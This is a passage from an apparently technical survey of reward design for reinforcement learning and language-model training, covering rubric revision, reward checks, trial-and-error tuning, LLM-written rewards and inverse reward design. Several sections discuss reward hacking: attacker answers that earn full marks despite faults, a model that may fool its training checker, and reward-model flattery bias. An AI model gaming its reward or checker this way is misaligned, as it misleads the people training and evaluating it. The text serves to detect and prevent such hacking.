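Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, especially in medicine, so a trainer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping early.

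Random dropping works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If two duplicates each have a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved results for every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most instead lowered the 8B model's medical score to 27.0%, below its score with no remedy.

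Each of these results comes from a single training run. Dropout also can't penalize a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover, because every random selection of items is drawn from that rubric.

### Revising the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the judging and the criteria. The judge gives three scores for each criterion, and the method uses the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. For example, an answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study contains the required kind of content but doesn't satisfy the criterion.

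Training then pauses at intervals so that a language model can rewrite unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so a remark about regional differences would no longer satisfy it. The method accepts a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel's verdicts on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. It also raises the weights of criteria that the trained model often fails, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. Another reward depends on whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the trained model's answer.

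On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, three models trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The advantage was much smaller over improved versions of GRPO, which did not revise the rubrics. The best of these scored 0.2 to 1.8 points below MetaRubric, and one did slightly better than MetaRubric on difficult HealthBench prompts with the 4B model.

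Fan and Yoon also retrained the 4B model from the start with the final rubric. Its score on the difficult HealthBench prompts rose only from 8.8% to 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method. On a test of dental X-rays, training with the final rubric produced about a fifth of the full method's gain. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the model's mistakes at each stage. But ordinary GRPO with the original rubric reached 10.6% on HealthBench, so the final rubric did worse than the one it replaced. Each result comes from one training run, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

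### Repairing the rubric before training

A designer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model several roles, including attacking a rubric and repairing it. The attacker writes an answer that earns full marks despite a serious fault. For instance, if the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. The model then acts as a separate judge. If it confirms the fault, the repairer revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

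The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out faulty answers, probably because some of the repairs addressed faults that no real answer would have. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

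The repaired rubrics also produced better models in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics.

This is only indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking, because the researchers didn't compare the training judge with a stronger one as training went on. Their rubrics also give every criterion the same weight and add up the results. With about five criteria, an answer that misses the most important one can still earn 80% of the reward.

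## Testing and adjusting a reward

Faults in a reward get harder to find as a project goes on. A designer can check the formula on paper in an afternoon. Checking it against recorded behaviour requires collecting people's judgments, and finding out what an agent learns from it requires training one. It therefore makes sense to run the tests in that order, and to repair the reward only once they have shown what is wrong.

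### Eight checks on paper

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to the 19 driving publications in their review. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault. Failing any of the other four is a reason to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A component rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
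| Preference order | The reward ranks two outcomes the opposite way from nearly everyone |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would |
| Loophole | Trained agents repeat a bad behaviour that raises their return |
| Missing outcome | Something people care about has no component |
| Double counting | Two components measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to make agents perform better |
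| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the formula, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions that end an episode |

Double counting is easy to overlook. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car, although the collision penalty also covers harm to pedestrians and the repair-cost penalty also covers wear. The designer has to separate out the damage to the car before setting either weight.

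The loophole check needs an agent that has already learned something. The designer takes an episode with the bad behaviour and compares what it earned with what it would have earned without that behaviour. If the behaviour raised the total, the reward encourages it. The incentive tests on edited medical answers made the same kind of comparison before training.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications in detail. Eight of these were among the 13 that used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy. Most also evaluated their agents by measures other than return. If a car crashed often, a reader therefore can't tell whether the agent failed to optimize its reward or whether the reward itself encouraged driving that led to crashes.

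### How many safe trips pay for a crash

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. These are their estimated returns, without discounting, for three published rewards:

| Driving task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
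| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The first two rewards fail. In the CARLA task, the car receives 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for total collision damage. In the roundabout task, a collision subtracts 10, which the car regains in a fifth of a second at its best speed. Of the nine rewards that allowed a comparison between the crash and parking, seven gave the crash a higher return.

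The intersection reward passes, so the next question is how much risk it accepts. Let N be the number of safe trips that make up for one crash. Compared with parking, each safe trip gains 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and each crash loses 10.1 − 1 = 9.1, so the two balance when

$$N = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{parked}}} = \frac{9.1}{1.8} \approx 5.$$

A policy that makes six safe trips for every crash earns more than one that never drives. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes roughly every 110 metres.

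The collision penalty and the time penalty both contribute. The parked car loses 1 because the reward subtracts 0.01 for each step until time runs out. Without that time penalty, a safe trip would score 1, a crash −10 and parking 0, so N would double to 10. To require 10,000 safe trips per crash with the time penalty in place, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

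Knox and colleagues estimate that, under even the strictest of the nine rewards, an agent would score higher by driving than by not driving, even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. All the figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, but those assumptions would have to be enormously wrong to change the conclusion.

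Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty could teach an inexperienced agent never to move. They recommend starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The published rewards kept the penalty small instead of raising it.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

The paper checks use outcomes so extreme that nobody would argue about their order. For less obvious cases, a designer can ask people to rank recorded episodes, or *trajectories*, and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

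$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}.$$

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

Suppose a safe trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, but most people would rank parking higher. Their ranking would match the reward's on the other five of the six possible pairs of these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

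The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so this score looks respectable even though the one disputed pair determines whether the car should be allowed on the road. A designer should therefore read the disputed pairs as well as the score.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as both trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states and never end. If the designer compares short clips instead, the potential of each clip's last state doesn't cancel and can change the ranking.

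To test whether the coefficient helps, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. When participants saw only the two formulas, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

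The test conditions favored the method. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own success measure, not from a person, so it had no errors or inconsistencies. Participants also had only to choose between finished reward functions.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task, in which 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time a person had judged the recordings. Six participants saw the coefficient after each change, and agents trained on their final weights touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' weights. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Seeing the coefficient didn't save much work either, as participants who saw it changed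 the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a way to learn the weights directly from the judgments.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error, training agents until one behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The resulting reward may suit only one learning algorithm and its settings, and fail with others.

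Booth and colleagues measured this in the Hungry-Thirsty environment, where a reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated.

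| Change | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm from PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

How well a reward worked in one setting barely predicted how well it would work in another. One reward gave a total of 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this example because the difference was extreme. In 30 new runs, the averages were closer but still far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000.

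They also gave 30 experts an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. Only 14 wrote a reward whose best policy solved the task in every layout. Another 11 wrote one that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones.

One of those 11 rewards gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 1.0 for being neither, and 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.5 a step. Eating raises this to 1.0, but thirst returns after about ten steps, so a visit to the food gains roughly 5 over staying at the water. In the worst layout, the walk back takes nine steps at −0.05, which loses about 5 by the same comparison. The agent also has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and remain hungry forever. With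 the food three steps away, the walk back loses only 1.65, and the reward works.

The expert's four numbers are sensible ratings of how good each state is, but they fail as rewards because the agent maximises their sum over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts thought of rewards as ratings of states, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. Nearly all the experts (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

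Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had earlier tried a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The rank correlations are stronger evidence, because this criterion required a difference of only 2% of the highest possible total, and with only one algorithm.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, a fixed one that specifies the task and another that the designer may tune to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues likewise accept trial and error when designing shaping rewards, but they would change the true reward after watching an agent only if the designer had learned something about what people want.

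### Rewards written by language models

A language model can do the trial and error much faster than a person. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 in this loop:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains an agent on each one and scores the agents with a separate measure of success, the *fitness function*.
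3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score, and a log of each reward component's value at several points in training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the loop runs for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, which allowed up to 400 candidate rewards per task. On 24 of 29 robot tasks, the best reward matched or beat the one written by the researchers who had designed the task. The gains were largest for robot hands with many joints. Some of the best rewards correlated weakly or negatively with the human-written ones, so GPT-4 wasn't just copying familiar formulas.

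This method depends on the fitness function, which chose the winning reward in each round and also graded the final result. A fault in it would therefore pass into the reward without lowering the score. An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests how that could happen. They had GPT-4 revise the reward for a running humanoid based on a person's comments. The new agent ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one the fitness function had selected. Its gait was steadier, and the fitness function didn't measure steadiness.

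In many tasks, writing a fitness function is as hard as writing the reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to design rewards for a car-racing game without a fitness function in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, and a person commented on the winner.

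The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward experts had refined over a long time. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better placed than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards a round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward a round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
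| Ten rewards a round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments mattered more than the number of candidates. The vision-language model agreed with human judgments 74% of the time, nearly as often as humans agreed with each other (79%). But without a person to correct the search, most of the final agents collided or left the track too often.

The system also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard unpromising rewards before training. This probably didn't help, because the coefficient needed about 100 judgments to predict which agents would do better, and each run collected at most 40. Muslimani and colleagues used only 12 ranked trajectories, but a full ranking of 12 contains 66 pairs.

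When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match the best one, the correlation rose to nearly 1. The language model had kept choosing much the same components, and the rewards differed mainly in how it weighted them. The researchers had not paid special attention to the weights and list better tuning as an open problem.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had the language model also invent the success measures from a written description of the task. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so the method needs several runs to find a good one. Using the same model for both also removes an independent check, because if the model misunderstands the description, it can build the same misunderstanding into the reward and the measure that is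 supposed to catch it.

Papers from 2026 offer different solutions. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) keeps a separate fitness function, which scores each trained policy by simulated network performance. This suits fields that, like networking, have agreed performance measures. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks and has a language model write a reward for each, to reduce the need for human feedback or a long search. The designer then has to check for the usual problems with subgoal rewards.

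### What to watch during training

Eureka also provides evidence for logging each component separately. A single score shows that a reward failed but not which part to change. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without the component values, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Huang and colleagues based their weight adjustments on such a log, giving the language model each component's average return every 100 rounds of training. Total reward was on average 6.5% higher than with ordinary training across six robot tasks. The gain was about 4.3% without an extra reward component that the language model had also written. These are gains in reward, so they don't show that the robots served their designers' aims any better.

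A useful log records each component's average before weighting and its spread after weighting, which determines how much the component influences learning. For robots, it should give averages per step as well as per episode, since a robot that stays upright for longer also collects more penalties. The log should also include at least one score that isn't used in training. This invented log shows why. A language model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for the right format and 0.5 for a short answer, and a more careful checker grades it on separate questions.

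| Step | Correct | Format | Short | Total reward | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 55% |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 51% |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.31 | 44% |

The total reward rises throughout, which alone would suggest steady progress. The format component has saturated by step 100. This is usually harmless, but later changes in the total must then come from the other components. Between steps 100 and 200, the model's answers become shorter but less often correct. This is visible in the component log without any outside test, and the remedy is a gate or a constraint.

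After step 200, the correctness component rises sharply while held-out accuracy falls. No component looks bad, so the problem shows only in the held-out accuracy. The model may have found a way to fool the training checker, or it may have memorised the training questions. To find out which, the designer can run the training checker on the held-out questions. If the checker's scores there have risen too, it is accepting wrong answers. If they have fallen, the model has learned something that works only on the training questions.

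A sudden jump in any reward component is also a reason to watch the recordings, since the agent may have switched to a different kind of behaviour. When no outside score exists, a detector that compares the agent with a trusted policy can at least suggest which recordings to watch.

### When to stop

The reward is a poor guide to when to stop training because it can keep rising after quality has peaked, as it did with the cheaper judge in the rubric experiments. It is safer to save the agent at regular intervals, score each saved version on the held-out measure, stop when that score has clearly started to fall, and keep the version that scored highest.

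How large a drop must be to count as clear depends on the size of the test. With 300 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one score is about 2.9 percentage points, so a two-point drop at a single check is weak evidence of a real decline. Using the same questions each time reduces the noise in the comparison, and waiting for several falls in a row reduces it further. For rubrics, the self-internalization gap takes fewer resources to measure and can be tracked between these checks.

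Picking the best of many saved versions also makes the held-out score too high, because the chosen version's score was probably due partly to luck. If the designer then revises the reward in response to the same score, the score gradually becomes another proxy. The final evaluation therefore needs a test that nobody has used to make any choices.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can repair the formula after tests find a fault, or assume from the start that the formula is incomplete. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the second approach and proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. That evidence is reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt paths, but the robot later comes to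 lava, which the designer never considered.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they test. If v is the reward the designer wrote and w is a candidate for the true one, then

$$P(w \mid v) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta J_w(\pi_v)}}{\sum_u e^{\beta J_w(\pi_u)}},$$

where π_v is the behaviour that v produces in the test environment, J_w is that behaviour's return under w, and u runs over all the rewards the designer could have written. A larger β means a more reliable designer.

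Suppose the test map offers one route over five squares of grass and another that avoids them, and the designer writes a reward that leads the robot to avoid the grass. If grass is truly worth −1 a square, avoiding it is better by 5, and with β = 1 a designer would write such a reward 99.3% of the time. If grass is truly worth +1 a square, a designer would do so only 0.7% of the time. A robot that initially gave these two values equal probability would now give a probability of 99.3% to grass being worth −1.

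The test map has no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever value the designer had written for lava. The written value of 0 is therefore no evidence of lava's true value. If the robot started with −10, 0 and +10 as possible values, all three remain possible. A shortcut across one square of lava would save it 4 points. Averaged over the three values, the shortcut gains 4, but in the worst case it loses 6. Uncertainty doesn't protect the robot unless it also plans cautiously, for instance by choosing the route with the best worst case.

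Caution also makes the robot avoid a harmless bridge, for the same reason that it avoids lava. The robot must also be able to tell lava from dirt. The formula sums over every reward the designer might have written, and each one requires working out the behaviour it would produce, so large problems need approximations.

The experts in Hungry-Thirsty give a rough idea of how often the main assumption of inverse reward design holds. Eleven of the 30 wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in harder ones, which is the kind of mistake the method is meant to handle. But five others wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and an agent that assumed those designers had done well would draw the wrong conclusions from their rewards.

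Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan extended the idea in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines these into a probability distribution over the true reward. In Hungry-Thirsty, a designer could write one reward for when food and water are in neighbouring corners and another for when they are in opposite corners. The method would then treat both as evidence about the same true reward.

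### Does patching come to an end?

Most designers fix each exploit as they find it. In a small, fixed environment with a finite number of policies, the patching must eventually end if every patch only lowers the return of bad policies. But real patches usually have other effects. Adding a finishing reward for the circling boat, for example, creates a new weight that the designer can get wrong. A stronger agent can also find policies that the old one never did.

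Efforts to remove biases from language models' reward models have had limited success. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models. Biases concerning length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them, and the team found new ones, including a preference for the style of particular language models. Their own correction reduced the biases it targeted without making the reward models worse overall, so a targeted patch can work, but its success reveals little about how many other faults remain.

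*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward hacking will keep recurring as long as people optimise capable models against imperfect proxies, and that the risk grows with capability. The first claim fits the theory, since nearly every proxy is hackable in principle. The second is less certain, because the more capable models in AISI's tests did not try to cheat more often.

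To check whether patches to a reward are helping, designers can retrain the agent after each one and count the new exploits in a fixed number of episodes. If 300 randomly chosen episodes contain no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or 10,000 exploits in a million episodes. This bound applies only to the agent that produced those episodes, and further training can change the rate.

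Designers also tend to stop patching a reward once the agent looks fine, when the reward may still be wrong. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving publications, probably because the designers had noticed any such behaviour and adjusted the reward to remove it. But under seven of the nine rewards they could test, a car scored higher by crashing halfway through a trip than by staying parked.
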